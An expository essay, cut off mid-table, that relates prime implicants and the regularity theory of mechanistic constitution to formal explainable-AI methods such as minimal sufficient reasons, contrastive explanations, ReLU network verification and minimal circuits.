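# Minimal sufficient reasons, prime implicants and the regularity theory of constitution in neural networks

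## Minimally sufficient conditions in logic and in the philosophy of mechanisms

A minimally sufficient condition for an outcome is a combination of circumstances that guarantees the outcome, but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. Logicians and designers of electronic circuits have worked with such combinations, called prime implicants, since the 1950s. Around 2010, the philosophers Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke used the same kind of condition to distinguish the processes in an animal's brain that make up a mechanism, such as that of memory, from those that merely occur at the same time. Computer scientists have since arrived at the idea independently. In formal explainable AI, a field that looks for provable explanations of what trained models do, they compute minimal sets of inputs or internal components that guarantee a neural network's output.

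No publication seems to connect the philosophical work with the computational work, so the comparison between them is a reconstruction that depends on exact definitions in both.

### Implicants and prime implicants

A Boolean function takes variables that are each either 1 (true) or 0 (false) and returns 1 or 0. The running example is

f = (x1 AND x2) OR x3.

A case of this shape comes from Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, a paper about causation. A city has a wind farm and a nuclear plant. Let x1 mean that the wind farm is operational, x2 that there is wind, and x3 that the nuclear plant is operational. The city has power (f = 1) when the wind farm is operational and the wind blows, or when the nuclear plant is operational. Three variables allow eight cases:

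| x1 | x2 | x3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x1 or NOT x1. An implicant of f is a conjunction of literals that makes f true whatever values the remaining variables take. For example, x1 AND x3 is an implicant, because f is 1 in both rows where x1 and x3 are 1. So is x1 AND x2 AND (NOT x3), which is true in only one row. But x1 alone is not an implicant, because f is 0 in the row 100 (x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0).

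Three variables yield 26 non-empty, consistent conjunctions, and 11 of them are implicants of f. Most of the 11 contain literals they do not need. For example, "x1 and x3" still implies f after x1 is dropped. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if it loses any of its literals, and f has exactly two, x1x2 (short for x1 AND x2) and x3. The conjunction x1x2 is prime even though it is longer than x3, because neither x1 nor x2 alone implies f.

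Baumgartner and Falk define a minimally sufficient condition in nearly the same words, as a conjunction that suffices for an outcome while no proper part of it suffices. They also require the factors to stand for different natural properties with no logical, conceptual or metaphysical tie between them, because they study causation and want to exclude pairs such as a whole and its parts. Philosophers of constitution have to lift that restriction because they study such pairs.

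Besides sufficiency, these philosophers require a disjunction (an "or" of several conditions) that is minimally necessary, meaning that the outcome never occurs unless one of the disjuncts holds, and no disjunct is superfluous. An extension of the power example shows why. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever either plant is out of operation. If the alarm is silent, both plants are operational, so the city has power. Silence is then minimally sufficient for power, since a single factor has no part to drop, but it does not supply the city with electricity. The requirement of minimal necessity excludes silence because the nuclear plant is operational whenever the alarm is silent, so "x1x2, or x3, or silence" covers no case that "x1x2 or x3" leaves out. Neither x1x2 nor x3 can be dropped, because only x1x2 accounts for the row 110 and only x3 accounts for the row 001.

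In the regularity literature since Graßhoff and May (2001), such a disjunction is called a minimal theory of the outcome. Baumgartner and Falk reserve the term for something stricter, with good reason. In the same eight cases, the nuclear plant is operational if and only if either the alarm is silent or the city has power while the wind farm is out of operation. That statement passes both minimality tests, yet it runs backwards, from effects to one of their causes. Baumgartner and Falk therefore also test the whole set of such statements for redundancy. The backwards statement follows logically from the other two (for power and for the alarm), so it can be removed. Even for causes, then, the Boolean form alone does not determine the interpretation.

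Minimality does secure a connection with making a difference. For each literal in a minimal theory, there are two cases in which the rest of its conjunction holds and every other disjunct fails. The literal and the outcome are both present in one case and both absent in the other. For x1 in f, these cases are the rows 110 and 010. In both rows the wind blows and the nuclear plant is down, so whether there is power depends on the wind farm. Baumgartner and Falk prove that a true statement of this form is free of internal redundancy exactly when every literal in it has such a pair of cases.

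### Constituents

In the mechanistic approach, prominent in the philosophy of neuroscience since about 2000, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism responsible for it. A mechanism consists of things and what they do. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser takes examples from muscle contraction: calcium ions, actin filaments, and the binding and sliding they take part in. A thing that never does anything while the mechanism runs is not a component of it, and components are always components for a particular phenomenon. Many things inside a muscle fibre have no role in contraction, and some things that do, such as the neurotransmitter that arrives from a nerve, lie outside the fibre.

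A constituent is a part whose activity helps make up the phenomenon rather than causing it from outside. According to Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, a cause does not overlap with its effect in space and time, whereas the region where a constituent is active overlaps with the region where the phenomenon occurs. When a rat learns its way around a maze, for example, the activity of receptors in its hippocampus is part of the learning rather than an event that precedes it.

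It is hard to tell constituents from things that merely accompany the phenomenon. Carl Craver gives the example of blood flow in the brain, which rises during mental tasks, although stopping the rise would not stop a person from doing the task. His 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* contains the best-known test, mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part's activity is a constituent of a whole's behaviour if one can change the behaviour by intervening on the part and change the part's activity by intervening on the behaviour. If neither intervention has any effect, the part is irrelevant.

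The test matches what neuroscientists do, since they both damage parts to see what happens to behaviour and set animals tasks to see which parts become active. The problem is with the word "intervening". Craver takes it from a theory of causation in which a proper intervention on one variable affects another only through the first. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in that way. A phenomenon cannot change without some change in its constituents, so whatever changes the phenomenon also changes them directly. Harbecke raises a similar objection to many interventions on parts, arguing for example that when a drug blocks receptors in a rat's brain, there is no fact of the matter about whether it affects the learning directly or only through the receptors.

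In 2021 Craver and co-authors conceded part of this and replaced the test. They now treat a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and its constituents as whatever lies causally between the two. Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns constitution into a kind of causation, and that the new experimental criterion can confirm a constituent but never rule one out. Craver and his co-authors grant that it misses some constituents. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, so if one is removed the other keeps regulating it, although both are constituents. Similarly, switching off any single variable in the row 111 leaves f at 1, so an experimenter who changed one variable at a time from that row alone would conclude that none of them matters.

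### The regularity theory of constitution

Couch and Harbecke start from John Mackie's analysis of causes. Mackie (1965) proposed that what people call a cause is typically an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for the effect. For example, a short circuit that burns a house down is insufficient by itself, because there must also be something flammable nearby. The combination is sufficient, but would not be without the short circuit, and it is one of many ways for a house to burn. Couch (2011), as Kaiser reports, applies this to mechanisms. A component is not sufficient for the phenomenon by itself, but the mechanism it belongs to is, and would not be without it. The component is necessary only within that mechanism, since another mechanism without it may also suffice for the phenomenon.

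Harbecke's version, first published in 2010, is more formal. It concerns types of activity, not single occurrences. As he restated it in 2014, a type φ constitutes a type ψ if and only if:

1. φ occurs in a minimally sufficient condition of ψ, made up of φ and possibly further types X;
2. this condition is one disjunct in a disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions that is minimally necessary for ψ;
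3. whenever φ and X occur together, their occurrences are part of an occurrence of ψ, and that occurrence of ψ is in turn part of the combined occurrences of φ and X.

Conditions 1 and 2 repeat the minimal theory. Condition 3 makes this a theory of constitution rather than causation. Its first half requires the constituents to be where and when the phenomenon happens. Its second half requires the phenomenon to happen within the space its mechanism occupies, since it would be odd for part of a rat's learning to happen outside everything that makes it up.

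By itself x1 is insufficient for f, as the row 100 shows. It is a non-redundant part of x1x2, because x2 without it fails in the row 010. The pair x1x2 is sufficient but unnecessary, since f is also 1 in the row 001. So x1 is an INUS condition of f, and x1x2 OR x3 is the minimal theory of f. The variable x3 does not quite fit Mackie's acronym, because it is sufficient by itself, but Harbecke's definition covers it by allowing there to be no further types X. The truth table cannot settle condition 3, because whether x1 stands for a part of the system or for something upstream of it depends on what the variables mean.

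Harbecke's main example is spatial memory in rats. Neuroscientists explain it by a chain of four items, from lowest to highest: NMDA receptors become active at synapses in the hippocampus; those synapses undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in their strength; the hippocampus generates a map of the surroundings; the rat acquires a memory of the place. Part of the evidence is that rats learn a water maze badly when their NMDA receptors are blocked or their hippocampus is damaged. On Harbecke's reconstruction, each link means that the lower item, together with other types that may still be unknown, is minimally sufficient for the next one up, which may also have alternative minimally sufficient conditions that do not contain the lower item.

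The alternatives do occur, since some long-term potentiation, in a neighbouring area of the hippocampus, happens without NMDA receptors. Potentiation thus has the form of f, with receptor activity as x1, the unnamed factors that act with it as x2 and the other mechanism as x3. On reduction, Harbecke concludes that because there is a second mechanism, potentiation is identical to neither and is at a higher level than both. If x1x2 were the only mechanism, it would be both sufficient and necessary for potentiation, the two would occupy the same regions, and he would call them identical.

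Minimal sufficiency, unlike sufficiency, need not be transitive. Suppose B occurs exactly when A and X do, and C occurs exactly when X does. Then A and X together are minimally sufficient for B, and B is minimally sufficient for C, but A and X together are not minimally sufficient for C, because X alone suffices. So even if each item in a chain constitutes the one above it, we cannot infer that the bottom item constitutes the top one. Harbecke points out that, for this reason, constitution as he defines it is not obviously transitive.

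Kaiser objects that one version of the theory makes every phenomenon a capacity, which misdescribes what neuroscientists explain, and that the other version holds only between types and so presupposes a contested realism about biological kinds. Kaiser also doubts that the theory can exclude mere correlates. The silent alarm illustrates this problem. Minimal necessity rules out the alarm's silence only because the table includes cases where the alarm sounds and the power is on. If nobody had recorded such cases, silence would have looked as good as any other condition.

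That difficulty is practical as well as philosophical. To find minimally sufficient conditions by experiment, a researcher would ideally observe the factors in every combination, but the parts of a mechanism often act on each other. If one part's activity causes another's, the researcher can observe the second without the first only by interfering further, which spoils the comparison. In a later paper, Harbecke responds by introducing sets of types that satisfy "independent instantiability", meaning roughly that each type can occur with or without the others. He acknowledges that the theory is deterministic. Under the theory, the phenomenon must occur once the mechanism is in place and cannot occur without a mechanism, which is a strong assumption for brains.

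### Computing minimally sufficient conditions

Social scientists have been extracting minimally sufficient conditions from tables for decades. Charles Ragin introduced Qualitative Comparative Analysis in 1987 for comparing small numbers of complex cases, such as countries that did or did not have a revolution. It originally used a procedure that Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey had developed in the 1950s to simplify logic circuits. One lists the rows in which the outcome occurs, merges any two that differ in a single variable, striking out that variable, and repeats until nothing more merges. For f the list is 001, 011, 101, 110 and 111. The rows 110 and 111 merge into 11–, where the dash marks a variable that no longer matters. The four rows ending in 1 merge in pairs and then into ––1. This leaves 11– and ––1, the prime implicants x1x2 and x3. A second step selects a smallest set of prime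 implicants that covers every row on the list. Here it keeps both, but in other functions some prime implicants are superfluous.

A newer method, Coincidence Analysis, is explicitly based on the regularity theory of causation. Neither it nor Qualitative Comparative Analysis was designed for constitution, but Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt tested both on it in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*. They wrote out the table for a made-up mechanism with three factors on one level and seven on the level below, then ran standard software on it. Qualitative Comparative Analysis returned 32 candidate equivalences and Coincidence Analysis 160 models. None was an adequate model of both levels, because the programs don't distinguish constitution from causation. Their own script separates the two only after the user specifies which factors belong to which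 level, and even then it often returns many models. This result supports the point about condition 3. Finding the minimally sufficient conditions is a routine calculation once the table is complete, but the information about parts and levels must come from elsewhere.

### A neural network as a graph

For a trained neural network some of that information is available from the start, because engineers have the complete wiring diagram. A simple network is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. The nodes are called units, and they stand in layers, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each connection has a number attached, its weight, and each unit beyond the input has another, its bias. A unit multiplies every value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and adds its bias. Most hidden units then apply a simple non-linear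 function. The commonest in the work on formal verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

activation = max(0, w1a1 + w2a2 + … + wnan + b).

Here a1 to an are the incoming values, w1 to wn are the weights, and b is the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good enough on a set of examples.

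Two hidden units are enough to compute f. The first, h1, receives x1 and x2 with weight 1 each and a bias of –1, so its activation is max(0, x1 + x2 – 1). For inputs of 0 or 1, this is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second, h2, passes on x3 unchanged, with weight 1 and no bias. The output unit, which has no ReLU, adds the two activations and a bias of –0.5, and a positive result means "true". For the input 110 the output is 1 + 0 – 0.5 = 0.5, and for 100 it is –0.5. The other six rows also match the table.

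We can look for minimally sufficient conditions for a positive output among the inputs or among the hidden units. Among the inputs, they are x1 = 1 together with x2 = 1, and x3 = 1 alone. Computer scientists call a set of input features a sufficient reason in a given case if the features' values guarantee the classifier's output. Among the hidden units, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 each guarantee a positive output, whatever the value of the other unit. The hidden units are plainly parts of the network, but the inputs perhaps are not, since they arrive from outside. This difference matters for whether either kind of set picks out constituents. An experimenter can also set h1 to 1 while x1 is 0, a combination that never arises when the network runs undisturbed on inputs of 0 and 1. Such a manipulation takes one line of code in a network but is laborious in a brain, if it is possible at all.

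## Minimal sufficient reasons over input features

Minimally sufficient conditions in a network are easier to look for first among its inputs, because the definition then needs only the function from inputs to output, not the wiring. A feature is an input variable, such as a pixel of an image or one answer on a loan application. A classifier is a function f that assigns every combination of feature values to a class, such as "grant" or "refuse".

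### Sufficient reasons and prime implicants

Take a classifier f and one particular input v. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the output f(v) if the following holds:

for every input x, if x agrees with v on all the features in S, then f(x) = f(v).

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output on an input v if fixing those features at their values in v keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features is trivially sufficient, since only v itself agrees with v on every feature. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient.

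In the power example, let v be 111, where both plants are operational and the wind blows. Of the eight sets of features, five are sufficient: {x1, x2}, {x3}, and the three larger sets that contain x3. Of these five, only {x1, x2} and {x3} are subset-minimal, and they match the two prime implicants of f.

The match holds in general. The values that v gives to the features in S form a conjunction of literals. S is a sufficient reason exactly when that conjunction is an implicant of "the output is f(v)", and removing a feature from S removes one literal from the conjunction. The subset-minimal reasons are therefore the prime implicants of the output that are true of v. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes prime implicants, which depend on the whole classifier, from explanations, which must also be true of the input at hand. At 101, for example,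 x1x2 is false, so {x3} is the only minimal reason. At 100 the output is 0, so the relevant prime implicants are those of NOT f, namely (NOT x1)(NOT x3) and (NOT x2)(NOT x3). Only (NOT x2)(NOT x3) is true of 100, so the only minimal reason for the power cut is {x2, x3}, meaning that there is no wind and the nuclear plant is down.

A minimal sufficient reason thus has the form that Harbecke's first condition requires of the activities in a mechanism, except that it must also be true of a given case and need not belong to a minimally necessary disjunction. For example, g = (x1 AND x2) OR ((NOT x1) AND x3) has two minimal sufficient reasons at the input 111, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. But the minimal theory of g does not include x2x3 as a disjunct. It would be superfluous, because whenever x2 and x3 are both 1, either x1x2 or (NOT x1)x3 already holds.

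### Where the idea came from

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced prime implicants as a way to explain machine-learned decisions. Their classifiers compute the probability of a class from the features and return "yes" when it passes a threshold. In one made-up example, a university admits students based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and a good grade average. A student with all four is admitted, and the decision has three minimal reasons: experience and good grades; experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and good grades. The first reason has two features and the others have three, so a subset-minimal reason is not always the smallest one.

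The same paper has a real case in which the size of a reason depends on the values the other features may take. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by 16 votes, and looked at one Republican with seven yes-votes. They first turned as many of his yes-votes as possible into no-votes without changing the classifier's answer, leaving his no-votes alone. Three yes-votes were enough to keep the answer "Republican" when the other thirteen votes were all no. They then let the other votes take any values, as the definition of a sufficient reason requires, and the shortest reason grew to nine votes, four yes and five no.

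To find these reasons, Shih and colleagues first translated the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one feature at a time. The diagram for the votes had 630 nodes, but in the worst case a diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, instead wrote the model as a set of constraints and ran a general-purpose solver on it once for each question, which allowed them to explain neural networks.

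They called the result an "abductive explanation", after abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Shih and colleagues had called it a prime-implicant explanation, and Darwiche and Hirth introduced "sufficient reason" in 2020. Usage still varies on whether these terms imply minimality. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, count any set with the guarantee as a sufficient reason, as defined above. Researchers in Ignatiev's line of work call a set that may not be minimal a "weak" abductive explanation.

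### Dropping features one at a time

A classifier with 30 features has about a billion sets of features, too many to check one by one. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper gives a procedure that needs only 30 checks. It uses a verifier, a program that either proves that a set is sufficient or finds a counterexample, an input that agrees with v on the set but has a different output. The procedure starts with all the features and goes through them in some order. For each feature, it runs the verifier on the current set without that feature, then removes the feature permanently if the smaller set is sufficient and keeps it otherwise.

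One pass always ends in a subset-minimal set, and the proof takes three lines:

1. Sufficiency is monotone: if S is sufficient and T contains S, any input that agrees with v on T also agrees with v on S, so its output is f(v), and T is sufficient.
2. The current set is sufficient throughout, because the full set is, and a feature leaves only when the rest suffices without it.
3. If the pass kept feature i, the current set without i was insufficient at that moment; the final set is no larger, so by line 1 it is insufficient without i too.

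Since this holds for every feature in the final set, no proper subset of it can be sufficient. The argument depends entirely on line 1, because if a set could pass a test that a superset of it failed, checking each feature only once would not guarantee minimality.

The network for f from the previous section shows the procedure at work. Its output is

step(relu(x1 + x2 – 1) + x3 – 0.5),

where step returns 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. At the input 111, two different orders run as follows. The fourth column gives the lowest number that can reach the step function when the remaining features take any values.

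| Order | Feature under test | Features still held at 1 | Lowest value before the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | 0.5 | drop x3 |
| | x1 | x2 | –0.5, at 010 | keep x1 |
| | x2 | x1 | –0.5, at 100 | keep x2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2, x3 | 0.5 | drop x1 |
| | x2 | x3 | 0.5 | drop x2 |
| | x3 | none | –0.5, at 000 | keep x3 |

The order x3, x1, x2 returns {x1, x2}, and the order x1, x2, x3 returns {x3}. Both sets are correct and minimal, but the first is twice the size of the second. The results are the same if the features may take any value between 0 and 1, because the lowest value is still 0.5 in the rows where it was 0.5.

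The pass can find any minimal reason, given the right order. Suppose R is a minimal reason and the order puts its features last. While the pass tests the other features, the current set always contains all of R, so by line 1 it remains sufficient without the feature being tested, and the pass drops that feature. Only R is then left, and none of its features can be dropped because R is minimal. A single run finds one minimal reason, which depends on the order, but an input can have a great many.

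### Contrastive explanations

Someone refused a loan may care more about what could have prevented the refusal than about what guaranteed it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, with all other features held fixed, to give a different output. At 111 the power fails only if the nuclear plant goes down and either the wind farm fails or the wind drops. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Each has two members, which is why the experimenter who switched off one variable at a time from 111 found that nothing mattered.

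The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. A set S is a sufficient reason if and only if it hits every contrastive explanation:

- Suppose S misses some contrastive explanation C. Then one can change the features in C so that the output flips, while every feature in S keeps its value. So S is not sufficient.
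- Suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with v on S and has a different output. The features on which it differs from v all lie outside S, and they contain a contrastive explanation, which S misses.

The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and a similar argument gives the reverse. At 111, the minimal sets that hit both {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are {x3} and {x1, x2}, and the minimal sets that hit both of those are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues derive this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem on diagnosing faulty systems, which relates minimal sets of conflicting assumptions to minimal sets of assumptions to give up. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the proof to inputs in which some features have no value.

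Two consequences are useful in practice. First, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive explanation. Second, if a contrastive explanation has only one feature, that feature occurs in every minimal reason, because a hitting set must contain it. The input 100 illustrates both, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses it with the same function f. The contrastive explanations are {x2} and {x3}, the only minimal reason is {x2, x3}, and x1 appears in none of them. The state of the wind farm makes no difference when there is no wind and no nuclear plant.

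Some authors call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". This notion differs from the minimal necessity of the previous section because a contrastive explanation concerns a single input and some change to it.

Single-member contrastive explanations can also reveal that a classifier relies on a flaw in its training data. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from ones generated by a neural network. For one real image of a 6, they plotted every pixel whose change alone would flip the output. Many lay at the edge of the picture, far from the digit. Generated images often had a few grey pixels there and real ones seldom did, so the model had learned to use a defect of the generator.

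### Finding the smallest reason

The deletion procedure may return {x1, x2} even when {x3} is sufficient. Finding a cardinality-minimal reason, one with as few features as possible, takes a different method. Ignatiev and colleagues built one in 2018 using hitting sets. Their program keeps a list, initially empty, of feature sets that every sufficient reason must hit, meaning it must contain at least one feature from each. In each round, the program picks a smallest set that hits everything on the list and runs the verifier on it. If the set is sufficient, the search ends. If not, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the program adds the set of features on which the counterexample differs from v to the list.

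At 111 the run might go like this:

1. The list is empty, so the smallest hitting set is empty too. Holding nothing fixed allows 000 as a counterexample, which differs from 111 on all three features. The list is now {x1, x2, x3}.
2. The program picks {x1}. The counterexample is 100, which differs on x2 and x3, and {x2, x3} joins the list.
3. The program picks {x2}. The counterexample is 010, and {x1, x3} joins the list.
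4. The only single feature that hits all three sets is x3. The verifier proves {x3} sufficient.

The sufficient reason found this way has the fewest features possible. Changing the features in any listed set can flip the output, so every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each listed set, and none can be smaller than the smallest set that does. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas the deletion procedure needs at most one check per feature.

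### How a solver checks a ReLU network

Both methods leave the hard part to the verifier. For a network of ReLU units, Ignatiev and colleagues used a translation that Fischetti and Jo had published in 2018. It turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The only non-linear piece is the ReLU. For the hidden unit that computes relu(x1 + x2 – 1), the translation is:

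- x1 + x2 – 1 = y – s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0;
- z is either 0 or 1;
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0;
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0.

Here y is the unit's activation, and s is the amount by which the incoming sum falls below zero. If the sum is 3, then y = 3 and s = 0, and if it is –2, then y = 0 and s = 2. The switch z ensures that at least one of y and s is zero. Without it, a sum of 1 would also permit y = 5 and s = 4, although a ReLU would output 1.

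To check whether a set of features is sufficient, one adds the values of those features to the list, along with the requirement that the output be different, and leaves the other features free. In the example, this requirement is y + x3 – 0.5 ≤ 0. A solution to the whole list is a counterexample, and if there is none, the set is sufficient.

At the input 111, fixing {x2} sets x2 = 1. The list then has a solution with x1 = 0, x3 = 0 and y = 0, which is the counterexample 010 from the table. Fixing {x1, x2} sets both features to 1, so y – s = 1. If z = 1, then y = 0 and s = –1, which the list forbids. If z = 0, then s = 0 and y = 1, and the list requires x3 ≤ –0.5, which no permitted value of x3 meets. The list therefore has no solution, which proves that {x1, x2} is sufficient.

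With k hidden units there are up to 2^k settings of the switches, or about a million for 20 units. Solvers rule out most of these in bulk, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with k. For a network with several classes, the constraint is that some other class scores at least as high as the original one. The program can omit the final step that turns scores into probabilities, because that step never changes which score is highest.

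### The first experiments on networks

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues used networks that were tiny by later standards, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. They trained the networks on twelve public datasets, mostly medical, with 9 to 32 features and between 164 and 691 records. They gave each method 1,800 seconds on a laptop to explain all the records in a dataset.

The deletion procedure finished on all twelve datasets, with an average time per record between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds. Averaged over the datasets, its reasons contained 60.5% of the features, and on most datasets at least one record needed every feature. The search for smallest reasons failed to finish on three datasets. On the other nine, its reasons contained 52.6% of the features on average, against about 58% for the deletion procedure. This is a modest gain for the extra time. On a dataset of hepatitis patients,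 for instance, the average time per record rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues called the advantage of smallest reasons "questionable".

They also reexamined the Republican with seven yes-votes. Four networks that they trained separately on the voting data gave minimal reasons of three to five votes for his classification, where Shih and colleagues' classifier had needed nine. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but the comparison does not establish that, because the reasons belong to different classifiers. A reason with three of the 16 votes fixes the output for 8,192 of the 65,536 possible voting records, and a reason with nine votes fixes it for 128. When a reason is short, a few features override all the others, which may be good or bad.

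Images were harder. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, a minimal reason took 53 seconds on average and contained about 64% of the 784 pixels. No search for a smallest reason finished within an hour. The order of deletion also affected which pixels remained. When the procedure went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it dropped the top of the picture and kept the bottom, whatever the digit looked like. When it started with the pixels farthest from the centre, it kept pixels near the middle, which looked more sensible to a human eye. Both reasons came with a proof, so the proof alone is no ground for preferring the one that looks more sensible.

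Ignatiev and colleagues still used Fischetti and Jo's translation in 2026, on networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Across 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with up to 60 features, guaranteeing the output took a large share of the features, with half of the minimal reasons containing 15 or more. Changing the output usually took only one feature, the size of the typical contrastive explanation. Other groups have since used faster verifiers to reach larger networks.

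### Checking heuristic explanations against proofs

Most tools that explain classifiers don't prove that their explanations are correct. LIME samples inputs close to the one in question, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on them, and reports the features with the most weight in that model. Anchor looks for a set of feature values that keeps the output the same with high probability when the other features vary at random. A single call to a verifier can check whether such a set is sufficient, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for thousands of inputs. Their classifiers were boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees (50 per class) and are easier than neural networks to translate for a solver.

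In one example, a toy model sorts animals into classes. Anchor explained its classification of a pit viper as a reptile by "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". A toad in the dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A proved minimal reason for the viper's classification is longer: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, and a tail.

Explanations on five larger datasets, about income, loans, reoffending and credit, fell into three groups. Some were insufficient, meaning that a counterexample exists. Others were minimal, meaning that they were sufficient and no feature could be removed without losing sufficiency. The rest were sufficient but contained unnecessary features.

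| Dataset | Inputs | LIME insufficient | Anchor insufficient | LIME minimal | Anchor minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

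Anchor's explanations were short partly because they left out features needed to guarantee the prediction. On the German credit data, they averaged 2.2 of the 21 features, while the proved minimal reasons averaged 9.0. LIME's user must set the length of the explanation, so Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the length of a proved reason. LIME still usually picked an insufficient set of features.

These figures come from a strict test. A single counterexample among the possible inputs makes an explanation insufficient, even if that input combines values that no real applicant has. Anchor is designed only to find explanations that hold with high probability, so an explanation can fail this test and still meet Anchor's standard. Shih and colleagues had described an anchor as a probabilistic version of their prime-implicant explanation. The percentages therefore measure how rarely the heuristics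 find a sufficient reason in the strict sense. They do not measure how often a user would be misled, although the toad was a real entry in the data.

Ignatiev and colleagues also used the verifier to repair insufficient explanations. They ran the deletion procedure but tried to remove all the other features before those that LIME or Anchor had picked. The proved reason therefore tends to stay close to the original explanation, though it may not be the closest one possible, which would be much harder to find.

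## Minimal sufficient circuits and four meanings of minimal

A minimal set of input features does not identify which parts of the network produce the output. To find those parts, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, proposed as the source of a particular behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. The components can be single units or larger pieces, such as the filters of an image network, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, or the attention heads of a language model, which carry information from one word to another.

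Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on the test used. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) extends the methods of formal explainable AI from input features to circuits. It writes the test as a condition Φ(C, G), which is true if the circuit C is faithful to the whole network G, meaning that C reproduces G's output within a stated tolerance over a stated set of cases. The test must also specify the values of the components outside C while C runs, because the units they feed still need input from them. The simplest choice is to set these values to zero.

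In the power network, both hidden units have activation 1 at the input 111, so the value before the final step is 1 + 1 – 0.5 = 1.5. Setting either unit to zero leaves 0.5, which is still positive, and setting both to zero leaves –0.5. {h1} and {h2} are therefore both faithful circuits if faithfulness only requires the answer at 111 to stay the same. Neither is faithful if the circuit must give the right answer on all eight inputs, because the network fails at 110 without h1 and at 001 without h2. At 000 the empty circuit also gives the right answer, since the output unit's bias alone produces "false". Search procedures for circuits therefore usually assume that the empty circuit fails the faithfulness test.

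### Four kinds of minimal circuit

For features it was enough to distinguish subset-minimal from cardinality-minimal sets. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- A locally minimal circuit is faithful, and removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- A subset-minimal circuit is faithful, and no proper subset of it is faithful.
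- A cardinality-minimal circuit is faithful, and no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

The weakest of these, quasi-minimality, comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They call the component whose removal breaks the circuit a "breaking point" and require a search to return it along with the circuit.

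Hadad and colleagues distinguish the four meanings with a toy network of six gates. The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and combines the gates' outputs by XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of the values it receives are 1. The gates compute v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, and v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0.

| x1 | x2 | v1 | v2 and v3 | v4 and v5 | v6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
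| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
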